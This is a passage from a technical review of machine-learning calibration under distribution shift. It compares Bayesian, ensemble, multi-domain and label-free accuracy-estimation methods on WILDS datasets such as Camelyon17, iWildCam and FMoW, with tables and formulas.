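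| Laplace | −20.3 | −5.2 | −44.9 | −59.0 |
| Bayes by Backprop | −26.8 | −9.3 | −29.3 | −44.8 |
| Ordinary ensemble | −7.5 | −1.5 | −12.8 | −27.1 |
| SWAG ensemble | +8.2 | −3.3 | −12.4 | −27.0 |
| Laplace ensemble | −7.2 | +4.6 | +2.0 | −12.3 |

The single-network methods ranked differently on natural shifts than on corrupted images. SWAG was almost perfectly calibrated on average under the heaviest corruption, but on iWildCam and FMoW it improved on ordinary training by only 2 to 3 points. Bayes by Backprop was the most overconfident method in the table on corrupted images, but it beat ordinary training on both natural shifts. Dropout, which had done well in the 2019 study, made almost no difference on either WILDS dataset.

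Differences in how the methods were applied may explain some of this. For CIFAR-10, Bayes by Backprop covered nearly the whole network, which was trained from random weights. For the WILDS tasks, it covered only the last layer of a pretrained network. The corrupted and natural columns therefore differ in the version of the method as well as the kind of shift.

The Laplace approximation, applied only to the last layer in all these experiments, worked well on iWildCam but not on FMoW. On iWildCam it was the best-calibrated single-network method, reducing overconfidence from 14.0 to 5.2 points while lowering accuracy by 1.4 points. On FMoW it was worse than ordinary training, and overall accuracy dropped from 51.8% to 37.1%, so the approximation had damaged the classifier itself. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that the approximation itself seems to have failed, and that too few samples of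 the weights cannot be the only cause, because going from 10 samples to 1,000 raised worst-region accuracy only from about 22% to 24%. They note that other researchers got better results on FMoW by starting from networks already trained on it, so the failure may be specific to their own set-up.

On FMoW, the Laplace ensemble has the best signed error over all regions, at +2.0. Its ordinary ECE is 5.9% and it is overconfident by 12.3 points in the worst region, so the low signed error is partly due to overconfidence and underconfidence cancelling out. It is also 5 points less accurate than the ordinary ensemble.

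In general, making the members of an ensemble Bayesian added little. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) later examined the same question across several datasets and designs. Once the ensembles were large enough, those with ordinary members consistently did better on in-distribution data than those with Bayesian members. Bayesian members did better on out-of-distribution measures, a trade-off similar to the one with textures.

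### Newer methods tested on tumour patches

Many new calibrators still have no published test on WILDS. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025), for example, evaluates its method on versions of CIFAR and ImageNet, including ImageNet-C at its highest severity. Such results are a weak basis for choosing a calibrator for a hospital, because some methods behave quite differently on corrupted images than on images from new sources.

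Among recent methods with results on the official Camelyon17 test hospital, the Gaussian-process classifier of Zheng and colleagues has one of the lowest calibration errors. It works on features from a pretrained pathology model and draws samples from the distribution over plausible classifiers. Their main competitor, a variational Gaussian process, replaces that distribution with a simpler bell-shaped one:

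| Classifier | ECE | Accuracy | Tumour patches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, sampled | 2.1% | 97.3% | 3.1% |
| Gaussian process, variational | 17.3% | 84.8% | 30.4% |
| Small neural network, same features | 18.9% | 81.1% | 37.7% |

The 88% reduction in ECE that they advertise is a fall from 17.3% to 2.1%. This is also a large improvement in absolute terms, though Zhang and colleagues reached 2.4% at the same hospital with their training method and no pathology model.

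The variational version missed 30.4% of tumour patches but raised practically no false alarms. Half of the test patches contain tumour, so the missed ones account for its entire error rate of 15.2%. It ranked tumour patches above normal ones as reliably as the sampled version, with an AUROC of 0.994 against 0.992, but its tumour probabilities were consistently too low at the new hospital. As with a change in tumour prevalence, adding a constant to the tumour logit would probably correct much of this error, whereas temperature scaling could not. Choosing that constant would require some labelled patches from the new hospital or a good estimate of how common tumour is there.

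Zheng and colleagues included neither a temperature-scaled network nor an ensemble in the comparison. They attribute the difference to better sampling but acknowledge that the two Gaussian processes also differ in other ways. One of their checks fits poorly with that explanation. The sampled version approximates a huge matrix of similarities between patches, and a closer approximation should bring it nearer to the true distribution. But on 50,000 patches from a related collection, the closest approximation gave a higher ECE (5.3%) than the crudest (4.5%).

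Recalibration can also depend on where a patch comes from. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* recalibrates using features that include the classifier's probability, the patch's position on its slide, and an indicator for each of the 20 slides from the two new hospitals. This kind of correction can adjust for staining differences between slides. However, it needs some labelled patches from a slide to learn the right adjustment for it, so it does not help with new slides that have no labels.

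Instead of a single probability, conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels, chosen to contain the true label at a promised rate, such as 90%. The usual guarantee holds only if calibration and test pictures come from the same distribution, and researchers are now trying to relax that condition. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tests on iWildCam with the natural change of cameras and with an additional change in species frequencies, so readers can see how much harder the combination is. The Camelyon17 test in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) is milder, with 90% of the patches from a familiar hospital and 10% from another. A promised rate of 90% on this mixture offers little protection to the new hospital, because label sets that were always right on familiar patches and always wrong on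 the new ones would still meet it.

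## Calibrating on several domains: theory and tests

Developers usually fit a confidence correction on pictures pooled from all their training hospitals or cameras. A correction that fits the pooled data well can still leave the confidence wrong at individual hospitals. Some researchers therefore correct or penalise calibration errors in each training domain separately, expecting the result to carry over better to new domains. The supporting theory covers simple linear models, and the tests on Camelyon17 and FMoW measured accuracy rather than calibration.

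### How pooling hides errors

Suppose a tumour classifier has a confidence of 0.8 on every patch from two hospitals:

| | Patches | Right | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 80% | 10% |
| Hospital B | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Pooled | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% | 80% | 0% |

The classifier is overconfident at A and underconfident at B, and the two errors cancel when the patches are pooled. A temperature fitted on the pooled patches would be exactly 1 and change nothing, whereas separate temperatures would be 1.64 for A and 0.63 for B. The pooled result also depends on the mix of hospitals: if 90% of future patches come from A, overall accuracy drops to 72% and the classifier becomes overconfident by 8 points, although nothing has changed at either hospital.

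Pooling can hide calibration errors but cannot create them. With the same bins throughout,

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} \le \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\text{ECE}_k ,$$

where $n_k$ of the $n$ pictures come from domain $k$. This holds because the pooled gap in each bin is a weighted average of the domains' gaps, which may have opposite signs.

*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats each ImageNet-C corruption at each severity as a domain. After temperature scaling, a ResNet-50 had an average ECE of 5.8% over the separate domains, but its pooled ECE, given in an appendix, was only 1.1%.

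Some of this difference is noise. With 100 bins and about 5,000 pictures per domain, a perfectly calibrated network would still have a measured ECE of about 4% if the pictures were spread evenly over the bins. Real confidences are less evenly spread, which reduces the noise. Comparing accuracy with average confidence is more convincing because it needs no bins. Within a domain, the two differed by 4.7 points on average, so much of the hidden error is real. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) argues that the limits of ECE on finite samples make it unsuitable for checking many subpopulations.

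The records may also omit the groups that matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) constructed data with three clusters. The classifier was overconfident in one, underconfident in another and well calibrated in the third, yet the pooled reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. Their method, which averages the errors of similar inputs, recovered the pattern without knowing the clusters, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. Their real data came from language models, so it is unclear how well the method would find a group of badly stained slides, for example.

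### Calibration on every training domain

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, argue that calibration in each domain is also a sign that a classifier does not rely on local cues. Let $f(X)$ be the predicted probability of tumour, $Y$ the label (1 for tumour) and $D$ the hospital. The classifier is calibrated on all training domains if

$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=\alpha,\ D=d) = \alpha$$

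for every training domain $d$ and every probability $\alpha$ that the classifier gives there. If patches with a probability of 0.9 contain tumour 85% of the time at one hospital and 95% at another, the features behind that 0.9 probably have a different meaning in each place.

A classifier is invariant if the true tumour rate at each predicted probability $\alpha$ is the same in all training domains, whether or not it equals $\alpha$. A classifier that is calibrated in all training domains is therefore invariant. Conversely, a single correction can calibrate an invariant classifier in all of them by replacing each $\alpha$ with the shared true rate. This correction never raises the squared error in any training domain.

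The two-feature problem used earlier to show a weakness of IRM illustrates the idea. Its first feature is equally reliable in both domains (90%), and its second is not (89% and 60%). If the classes are balanced and the features err independently, the true probabilities of tumour are:

| Evidence | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| First feature indicates tumour, second ignored | 90% | 90% |
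| Both features indicate tumour | 98.6% | 93.1% |
| First indicates tumour, second indicates normal | 52.7% | 85.7% |

A classifier that uses only the first feature can output 0.9 and be calibrated in both domains, but one that uses both features would need to output different probabilities for the same feature values in different domains. In a similar problem, Wald and colleagues found that only the intended classifier and a useless constant one were calibrated in both domains. The usual IRM penalty allows other solutions because it tests only a rescaling of the logits, whereas calibration has to hold at each output value separately.

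A classifier that is calibrated on every training domain is also calibrated on any mixture of those domains. If predictions made with 0.8 confidence are correct 80% of the time in both domains A and B, they are also correct 80% of the time in any mixture of patches from the two.

### What the theorem assumes

A new hospital is rarely a mixture of old ones, and the guarantee for other new domains needs stronger assumptions. In their main theorem, Wald and colleagues treat each image as a list of numerical features that follow Gaussian distributions within each class. Some features have the same distribution in every domain, while others, such as staining, have a mean and covariance specific to each domain. They also assume that tumours are equally common in every domain, the classifier is linear, and the data are unlimited.

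Let $s$ be the number of unstable features. If the classifier is calibrated on more than $2s$ training domains, and those domains are not aligned in some exceptional way, it must give every unstable feature a weight of zero. It is therefore calibrated in every other domain of the same kind.

The reason lies in the classifier's score $z$, a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the classes are balanced, and at hospital $i$ the score averages $m_i$ for tumour patches and $-m_i$ for normal ones, with variance $v_i$ in both. Bayes' rule then gives

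$$\ln\frac{P(\text{tumour}\mid z)}{P(\text{normal}\mid z)} = \frac{2m_i}{v_i}\,z .$$

A single classifier can be calibrated at every hospital only if $m_i/v_i$ is the same at all of them. Ignoring the stain ensures this, but with few hospitals it can also happen by coincidence. Suppose the score adds a stable feature (mean 1 for tumour, variance 1) to a stain feature:

| Hospital | Stain: mean for tumour, variance | $m_i$ | $v_i$ | $m_i/v_i$ | Accuracy | Average confidence |
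|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training hospital | 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 88% | 88% |
| Second training hospital | 0.5, 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.67 | 84% | 84% |
| New hospital | −1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 77% |

This classifier is perfectly calibrated at both training hospitals but relies heavily on stain. At the new hospital, where stain indicates the opposite class, it does no better than guessing, yet its average confidence is 77%. A third training hospital would almost certainly have exposed the problem, which is why more than two training domains are needed when there is one unstable feature.

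### Where real images break the assumptions

Wald and colleagues assume that the domain has no direct effect on the label. iWildCam violates this assumption because each camera has its own mix of species. Medical labels can violate it too. Slavutsky and Blei (2026) point out in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* that if hospitals use different diagnostic criteria, in general no set of image features can make the diagnosis independent of the hospital.

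Slavutsky and Blei model the difference instead. In their model, each hospital adds its own constant $\gamma$ to the logit, and they use the training hospitals to estimate how much $\gamma$ varies. For a new hospital, the model averages the predicted probability over the possible values of $\gamma$. Suppose a patch has a logit of 2, or a probability of 0.88, and the new hospital's $\gamma$ is equally likely to be +2 or −2. The probability is then either 0.98 or 0.50, so the model predicts 0.74. With two classes, this averaging lowers confidence without changing the predicted class. They report that their models outperformed invariance methods on a range of tasks with unseen domains.

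Real datasets are also finite, and large networks often fit them perfectly. Wald, Yona and colleagues studied a linear problem with two training domains and far more features than training examples in *Malign Overfitting* (2022). They prove that in some such problems, any classifier that separates the training classes with a clear margin will very probably have an error rate of at least 50% in some possible domain. Such classifiers also lose calibration across domains. An invariant classifier still exists, and a two-stage method that does not fit the data perfectly can find it. This is a reason to enforce calibration on held-out pictures, because a network that fits its training pictures perfectly has few errors there to learn from.

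Measured calibration is never exact. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui et al., 2024) extends the link between calibration and invariance to approximate versions of both. If a suitably weighted squared calibration error is at most $a$ for every domain, no further correction of the outputs can reduce the mean squared error in any of them by more than $2\sqrt{a}$. For $a = 0.0001$, the limit is 0.02. The result does not require Gaussian features or a linear classifier, but it covers only domains included in the calibration.

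### Accuracy gains on FMoW and Camelyon17

Wald and colleagues describe their theory as a motivation rather than a full justification, and they tested three practical methods on WILDS. Two of them use isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from old probabilities to new ones. The naive version fits the curve on pooled pictures, and the robust version minimises the squared error in the worst domain. The third method, CLOvE, fine-tunes the top layers of the network with a penalty for each domain:

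$$r_d = \frac{1}{n_d^2}\sum_{i,j} (c_i-p_i)(c_j-p_j)\,K(p_i,p_j)$$

Here $p_i$ is the confidence on picture $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $K$ gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. If a network is consistently overconfident at some confidence level, the products there are mostly positive and the penalty grows. CLOvE adds up the penalties from all domains, so calibration errors at one hospital cannot offset those at another.

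The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs. The FMoW figures are for the worst region in later years, and the Camelyon17 figures are for the fifth hospital.

| Original training | FMoW: original, robust isotonic, CLOvE | Camelyon17: original, robust isotonic, CLOvE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 32.6, 37.2, 44.2 | 66.7, 71.2, 75.8 |
| CORAL | 31.7, 33.9, 40.1 | 72.4, 76.8, 80.0 |
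| IRM | 31.3, 34.4, 42.2 | 70.9, 73.4, 74.0 |

Wald and colleagues report that CLOvE beat the strongest alternative by 7 points on FMoW and 2.8 on Camelyon17. The gains on Camelyon17 ranged from 0.6 to 4.5 points, and 2.8 is close to their average over the three rows.

These gains are in accuracy. The results do not include ECE at the new hospital or in the later years, so they don't show that the networks' confidence was right there. Isotonic regression can change accuracy because it may raise a tumour probability from 0.4 to 0.6, which changes the predicted label, while temperature scaling cannot change the label.

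CLOvE's gain on FMoW is well above the noise, since the standard deviations for both CLOvE and the original ERM network are below 2 points. On Camelyon17, CLOvE gains 9 points over the original ERM network, but that network's four-run average has a standard error of about 7 points because its standard deviation is 14.4 points. The Camelyon17 networks also trained on four hospitals instead of the official three, so their results cannot be compared directly with the official baseline.

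Extra training data may explain part of the FMoW result. CLOvE retrained several layers on validation images, but it is unclear from the description of the experiment whether these came from the training years or from 2013 to 2016. If they came from the later period, CLOvE had newer labelled images than the original network, and newer images raised worst-region accuracy by about 16 points in the mixed-to-test comparison. Fine-tuning on the same images without the penalty would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra data, but the results include no such control.

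Calibration across domains may also help in choosing between trained networks. Wald and colleagues trained 300 networks on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but is misleading in the test. Average ECE over the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with test accuracy. The network with the best accuracy on data like its training data had a test accuracy of only 11%. Choosing the network with the lowest ECE among those above an accuracy threshold gave 65%, but only if the threshold was below 75%, a limit that a developer would not know in advance.

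### Predicting a temperature for each picture

Yu and colleagues use the domains to improve confidence itself and leave the predicted classes alone. Their method, multi-domain temperature scaling, has three steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature $\hat{T}_k$ on labelled held-out pictures from each domain $k$.
2. Take the features $\psi(x)$ from the network's second-to-last layer for all these pictures, and fit a linear regression that predicts each picture's domain temperature from them:

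$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{k}\sum_{i} \bigl(\theta\cdot\psi(x_{i,k}) - \hat{T}_k\bigr)^2$$

3. For a new picture $x$, compute $\hat{\theta}\cdot\psi(x)$ and divide the logits by the result.

The user does not need to know which domain a new image comes from. If its features lie halfway between those of a hospital with temperature 1.2 and one with temperature 2.0, the image gets a temperature of 1.6. More flexible regression methods were not significantly better.

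They tested the method on ImageNet-C and two natural datasets. RxRx1, another WILDS dataset, contains microscope images of cells from different experiments. GLDv2 contains photographs of landmarks, divided among clients that each hold their own set. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on domains not used for calibration. The last column shows the average gap between a domain's accuracy and its mean confidence, which is computed without bins.

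| Dataset | Domains: calibration, test | ECE: uncorrected, one temperature, predicted temperatures | Gap: one temperature, predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 31, 45 | 6.9%, 5.7%, 4.6% | 4.0, 1.7 points |
| RxRx1 | 4, 14 | 26.2%, 13.8%, 5.3% | 13.7, 4.8 points |
| GLDv2 | 30, 14 | 11.4%, 10.8%, 9.8% | 9.4, 8.1 points |

Compared with a single temperature, ECE improved most on one natural dataset (8.5 points on RxRx1) and least on the other (1.0 on GLDv2). The gain on synthetic corruptions was close to the lower end, so the type of shift does not predict the benefit. A single temperature did especially badly on RxRx1, which left more to correct. On ImageNet-C, the gap fell by more than half, so binning noise probably masks some of the improvement.

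The ImageNet-C test was also fairly easy, because Yu and colleagues calibrated on clean pictures and severities 1 and 5, then tested on the severities in between. In a harder test, they calibrated on clean pictures and severities 1 to 4 and tested on severity 5. Predicted temperatures still helped the ResNet-50, whose ECE was 11.5% uncorrected, 8.0% with one temperature and 5.9% with predicted ones. But an EfficientNet did best uncorrected, with an ECE of 6.4%, against 10.5% with one temperature and 8.3% with predicted ones.

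Yu and colleagues mention new camera traps as a use for the method, but none of their experiments used iWildCam, Camelyon17 or FMoW.

### Three hospitals or 243 cameras

All these methods can fail if the training domains don't vary in the same ways as the next one. Yu and colleagues make this explicit in a bound on how far the learned correction is from the best one in a new domain:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \le \sum_k \alpha_k\,\varepsilon_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(\text{mixture},\text{new}) + \lambda + \text{sampling error}$$

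The first term is the error on the training domains, weighted to form the mixture that best resembles the new domain. The second is the remaining distance from that mixture to the new domain. $\lambda$ is small only if a single correction works for both the mixture and the new domain. More images from the same hospitals reduce the sampling error but not the distance.

Camelyon17 is a hard case because it has only three training hospitals. With three, the theorem of Wald and colleagues covers at most one unstable feature, but stain colour alone can vary in several ways. A regression that predicts temperatures would have only three values to learn from and would probably have to extrapolate to the fifth hospital, whose slides look unusual.

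iWildCam has 243 training cameras, enough in principle for 121 unstable features, and the test cameras are a random selection from the same collection. But the official set of held-out photographs from the training cameras has only 7,314 pictures, or about 30 per camera, too few for a reliable temperature at each. The 32 validation cameras have about 470 photographs each, so fitting separate temperatures on those is more realistic.

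The number of cameras also matters less than how much they differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove this for another linear-Gaussian model. If the unreliable features relate to the label in the same way in every training domain, no amount of data can identify them as unreliable. Otherwise, under further conditions, the number of pictures needed per domain is proportional to $1/(N\delta^2)$, where $N$ is the number of domains and $\delta$ measures how much they differ. Halving the differences quadruples the number of pictures needed per domain, while doubling the number of domains only halves it. Data from two hundred cameras in similar forest may therefore be of little use for a camera in open grassland.

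Slavutsky and Blei's approach also depends on having enough domains, because it requires an estimate of how much hospitals vary. Even if the constants at three hospitals were known exactly, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation would run from about half to six times the estimate. With 243 domains, the interval would stay within about 10% of the estimate.

Treating each slide as a domain would give Camelyon17 more domains, but tumour is much more common on some slides than on others. According to Koyun, splitting the data by whole slides would leave some parts with 0.1% tumour and others with 83%. This would violate the theorem's assumption of equal class frequencies.

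Calibration on two domains does not always carry over to a third. In the digit tests of Dong and colleagues, a network calibrated on both USPS and SVHN had an ECE of 1.5% on those domains but 16.2% on MNIST. Calibrating for many groups also uses labelled data that could have improved the classifier. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites earlier work in which, on some benchmarks, ordinary methods such as isotonic regression gave better calibration across groups than setting data aside for a separate multi-group correction.

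## Estimating error on new data without labels

A hospital that installs a tumour classifier soon has thousands of its own patches but at first no labels, so it cannot measure the classifier's accuracy on them. Several methods estimate accuracy from the classifier's outputs alone. Their estimates have been fairly close on FMoW and many synthetic corruptions, but much less so on Camelyon17.

### Average confidence as an estimate

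The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new pictures:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_k p_{ik}$$

If average confidence is used to estimate accuracy, the error is average confidence minus accuracy, which is the signed ECE with its sign reversed. The estimate is therefore exact only if the signed ECE on the new images is zero. Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 0.90 on 1,000 patches from a new hospital, so the estimate is 900 correct predictions. If only 780 are correct, the estimate is 12 percentage points too high, and this can't be detected from the unlabelled patches.

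Average confidence can estimate a model's accuracy if the model is calibrated on average, since overconfidence on some patches can cancel underconfidence on others. But ordinary networks are rarely calibrated on average under shift. Average confidence would have overestimated the accuracy of Seligmann and colleagues' single networks by 14 points on iWildCam and 35 on FMoW.

### Why every method needs an assumption

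The same unlabelled pictures can be compatible with different accuracies. Suppose a classifier labels dark patches "tumour" and pale ones "normal". At the old hospital, half the patches contain tumour, and 90% of tumour patches and 30% of normal ones are dark. Accuracy is 80%, and 60% of patches are dark. At a new hospital, only 36% are dark. There are at least two possible explanations:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Accuracy |
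|---|---|---|
| Tumour is rarer, at 10% of patches | How often tumour and normal patches are dark | 72% |
| Dark patches are rarer | How often dark and pale patches contain tumour | 83% |

The first is label shift and the second is covariate shift. Nobody can tell from the share of dark patches which one has occurred. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be identified only if the assumptions about the shift determine the label probabilities of the new pictures. So no method can work for every shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods assume these probabilities do not change. That assumption is doubtful at a new camera trap, where both the animals and the backgrounds differ.

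### Difference of confidences

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, start from the known accuracy on old data and subtract the fall in confidence:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}} = \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - (\text{conf}_{\text{old}} - \text{conf}_{\text{new}})$$

This method, difference of confidences (DoC), allows for overconfidence but assumes it is equal on old and new data. In the iWildCam experiment of Seligmann and colleagues, accuracy at the old cameras was 81.3%, and average confidence fell from 91.7% there to 84.8% at the new ones. Subtracting this 6.9-point drop from the old accuracy gives an estimate of 74.4%. The true accuracy was 70.8%, so DoC was off by 3.6 points, compared with 14 for average confidence.

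DoC fails when confidence does not respond to the shift. In FMoW's worst region, the single network's confidence was only 3.5 points lower than over the whole test set. Using the whole test set as the reference, DoC would estimate the region's accuracy at 48.3%, but it was 31.0%.

Guillory and colleagues also tested a second version of DoC, which uses labelled, artificially corrupted pictures to learn how much accuracy usually falls for a given fall in confidence. They compared it with other measures of shift on 12 types of ImageNet network. On types of corruption not used for fitting, DoC had an average error of 3.9 points. The Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of a network's features on two datasets, did equally well, so a test on corruptions alone would not have separated the two methods. On natural shifts, DoC's error rose to 5.0 points, while the Fréchet distance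 did no better than average confidence, whose error was 9.2.

The natural shifts in that comparison did not include the deliberately difficult ImageNet-A, where DoC was wrong by 39 points.

### A threshold on confidence

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts confident predictions instead of averaging confidence. Let $s(x)$ be a score such as the confidence on picture $x$. The developer chooses a threshold $t$ on labelled pictures from the old sources so that the share above it equals the accuracy there, and then applies the same threshold to the new pictures:

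$$P_{\text{old}}(s(x) \ge t) = \text{acc}_{\text{old}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{new}}(s(x) \ge t)$$

If a network classifies 80% of photographs from old cameras correctly, and its confidence is at least 0.7 on 80% of all photographs from those cameras, the threshold is 0.7. If its confidence is at least 0.7 on 65% of photographs from new cameras, its estimated accuracy on them is 65%.

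The estimate is correct only if the number of wrong predictions above the threshold equals the number of right predictions below it. The network does not have to be calibrated. With two classes, temperature scaling does not change the estimate, because it keeps patches in the same order of confidence and the threshold shifts with their confidence scores.

The next table gives the average absolute error in percentage points for a DenseNet-121 after temperature scaling on old data. This version of ATC uses the entropy of all the probabilities as its score.

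| Test data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, natural | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, natural | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| FMoW | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

On FMoW, average confidence without scaling misestimated accuracy by 33.5 points. The 2021 baseline lost 6.7 points of accuracy, so assuming no change would have been wrong by that much for that model. Scaled average confidence had a larger error than this assumption, while ATC had a smaller one.

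In this table, natural shifts are no harder than corruptions, but ATC did much worse when familiar classes contained new subgroups. Garg and colleagues combined ImageNet's classes into broader ones, such as types of animal, and tested on subgroups absent from training. For one set of 17 broad classes of living things, ATC's error was 4.2 points with familiar subgroups and 11.4 with new ones. For 26 broad classes of objects, it rose from 10.3 to 18.3.

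### Predicting new accuracy from old accuracy

Accuracy on new data may also follow from accuracy on old data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many kinds of classifier on the same data and plotted each one's new accuracy against its old accuracy. On several datasets the points lay close to a straight line after a probit transformation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

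$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. $R^2$ measures the fit, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect line. The iWildCam figures use macro F1 instead of accuracy:

| Test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| FMoW | 0.98 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | 0.88 |
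| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | 0.54 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.40 |

Under both synthetic and natural shifts, accuracy on the shifted data can be linearly related to in-distribution (ID) accuracy or not. On FMoW, the linear fit was good for both average and worst-region accuracy. On Camelyon17, networks with about 95% accuracy on ID patches had accuracies from about 50% to 95% at the test hospital. Variation between training runs does not fully explain this spread, because averaging each network over ten runs left $R^2$ at 0.39.

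Random colour changes during training raised the Camelyon17 figure to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging over runs. But all the networks trained this way had high ID accuracy, so the linear trend may not hold for less accurate ones. The test hospital's ten slides may also be too few to show a clear trend. When Miller and colleagues built CIFAR test sets from edited copies of a few pictures, the trend became much weaker, even though the number of test pictures was the same.

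A simple model helps explain when a line appears. Suppose the two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right).$$

If a shift multiplies the mean by $\alpha$ and the standard deviation by $\gamma$, it multiplies the number inside $\Phi$ by $\alpha/\gamma$ for every classifier, so the values before and after the shift fall on a straight line. Noise of equal strength in every direction changes the shape of $\Sigma$ and hurts some classifiers more than others. Consistent with this, noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images gave an $R^2$ of 0.93, compared with 0.44 for noise of equal strength in every direction.

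### Agreement between networks

Drawing Miller's line takes labels from the new source, which are exactly what the hospital lacks. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way round this. For two networks $h$ and $h'$, agreement is the share of pictures to which they give the same class, and counting it takes no labels. Wherever accuracies followed a line, agreements did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept:

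$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{new}}(h,h')) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{old}}(h,h')) + b$$

The developer fits $a$ and $b$ to many pairs of networks and puts them into the accuracy formula. On FMoW, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. For the 2021 baseline, which correctly classified 59.7% of images from the earlier years, the formula gives an accuracy of 54.5% on the later years. The measured accuracy was 53.0%.

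The method assumes that the two lines match, which has been observed for neural networks but not proved in general. The slopes and intercepts did not match for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests. The method also needs several networks, although checkpoints from a single training run are enough. With checkpoints, the method's average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1, a second test set for CIFAR-10.

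A refined version also uses how often the network being evaluated agrees with the others on the new data. The table compares this version with the other methods, including plain agreement, which estimates accuracy as the rate at which two networks agree. Errors are in percentage points.

| Test data | Agreement line | ATC | Average confidence | DoC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
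| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| FMoW | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| iWildCam | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 13.6 | 6.8 |

All the methods except plain agreement estimated error about as well on FMoW as on synthetic fog and snow, or better. Every method did worse on Camelyon17. Baek and colleagues say their method beats earlier ones even where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are not linearly correlated, but average confidence did slightly better on iWildCam.

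The figures for ATC, average confidence and DoC are somewhat optimistic because Baek and colleagues report, for each method, the better of the results before and after temperature scaling. A hospital without labels could not know which would be more accurate.

### Estimates after test-time adaptation

Adapting a network to the new images can make its accuracy easier to estimate. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, applied seven adaptation methods across three sets of synthetic corruptions and six natural shifts, including Camelyon17, iWildCam and FMoW. Most of the methods use unlabelled images to replace or retrain the batch-normalisation layers.

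On Camelyon17, TENT, a form of entropy minimisation, raised the $R^2$ of the linear fit from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. The fits also became much stronger on iWildCam and under Gaussian noise. On FMoW, the fits were already strong and stayed so, although adaptation did not improve accuracy.

The next table gives estimation errors in percentage points before and after TENT. The corruptions are at their highest severity.

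| Test data | True error rate | Average confidence | ATC | Agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 31.4, 15.4 | 17.4, 7.7 | 8.3, 4.3 | 5.9, 0.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 80.4, 56.6 | 17.3, 12.7 | 4.0, 6.0 | 6.0, 4.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 34.1, 14.4 | 21.7, 6.9 | 14.9, 3.0 | 13.5, 2.3 |
| iWildCam | 50.3, 47.4 | 23.9, 28.0 | 7.1, 5.4 | 2.8, 3.0 |

On Camelyon17, adaptation improved every estimator, probably in part because it removed more than half of the classification errors. After adaptation, ATC was almost as accurate as the agreement line. On iWildCam, adaptation did not improve the agreement line, and it made average confidence a worse estimate, probably because the model became more overconfident, a known risk of entropy minimisation.

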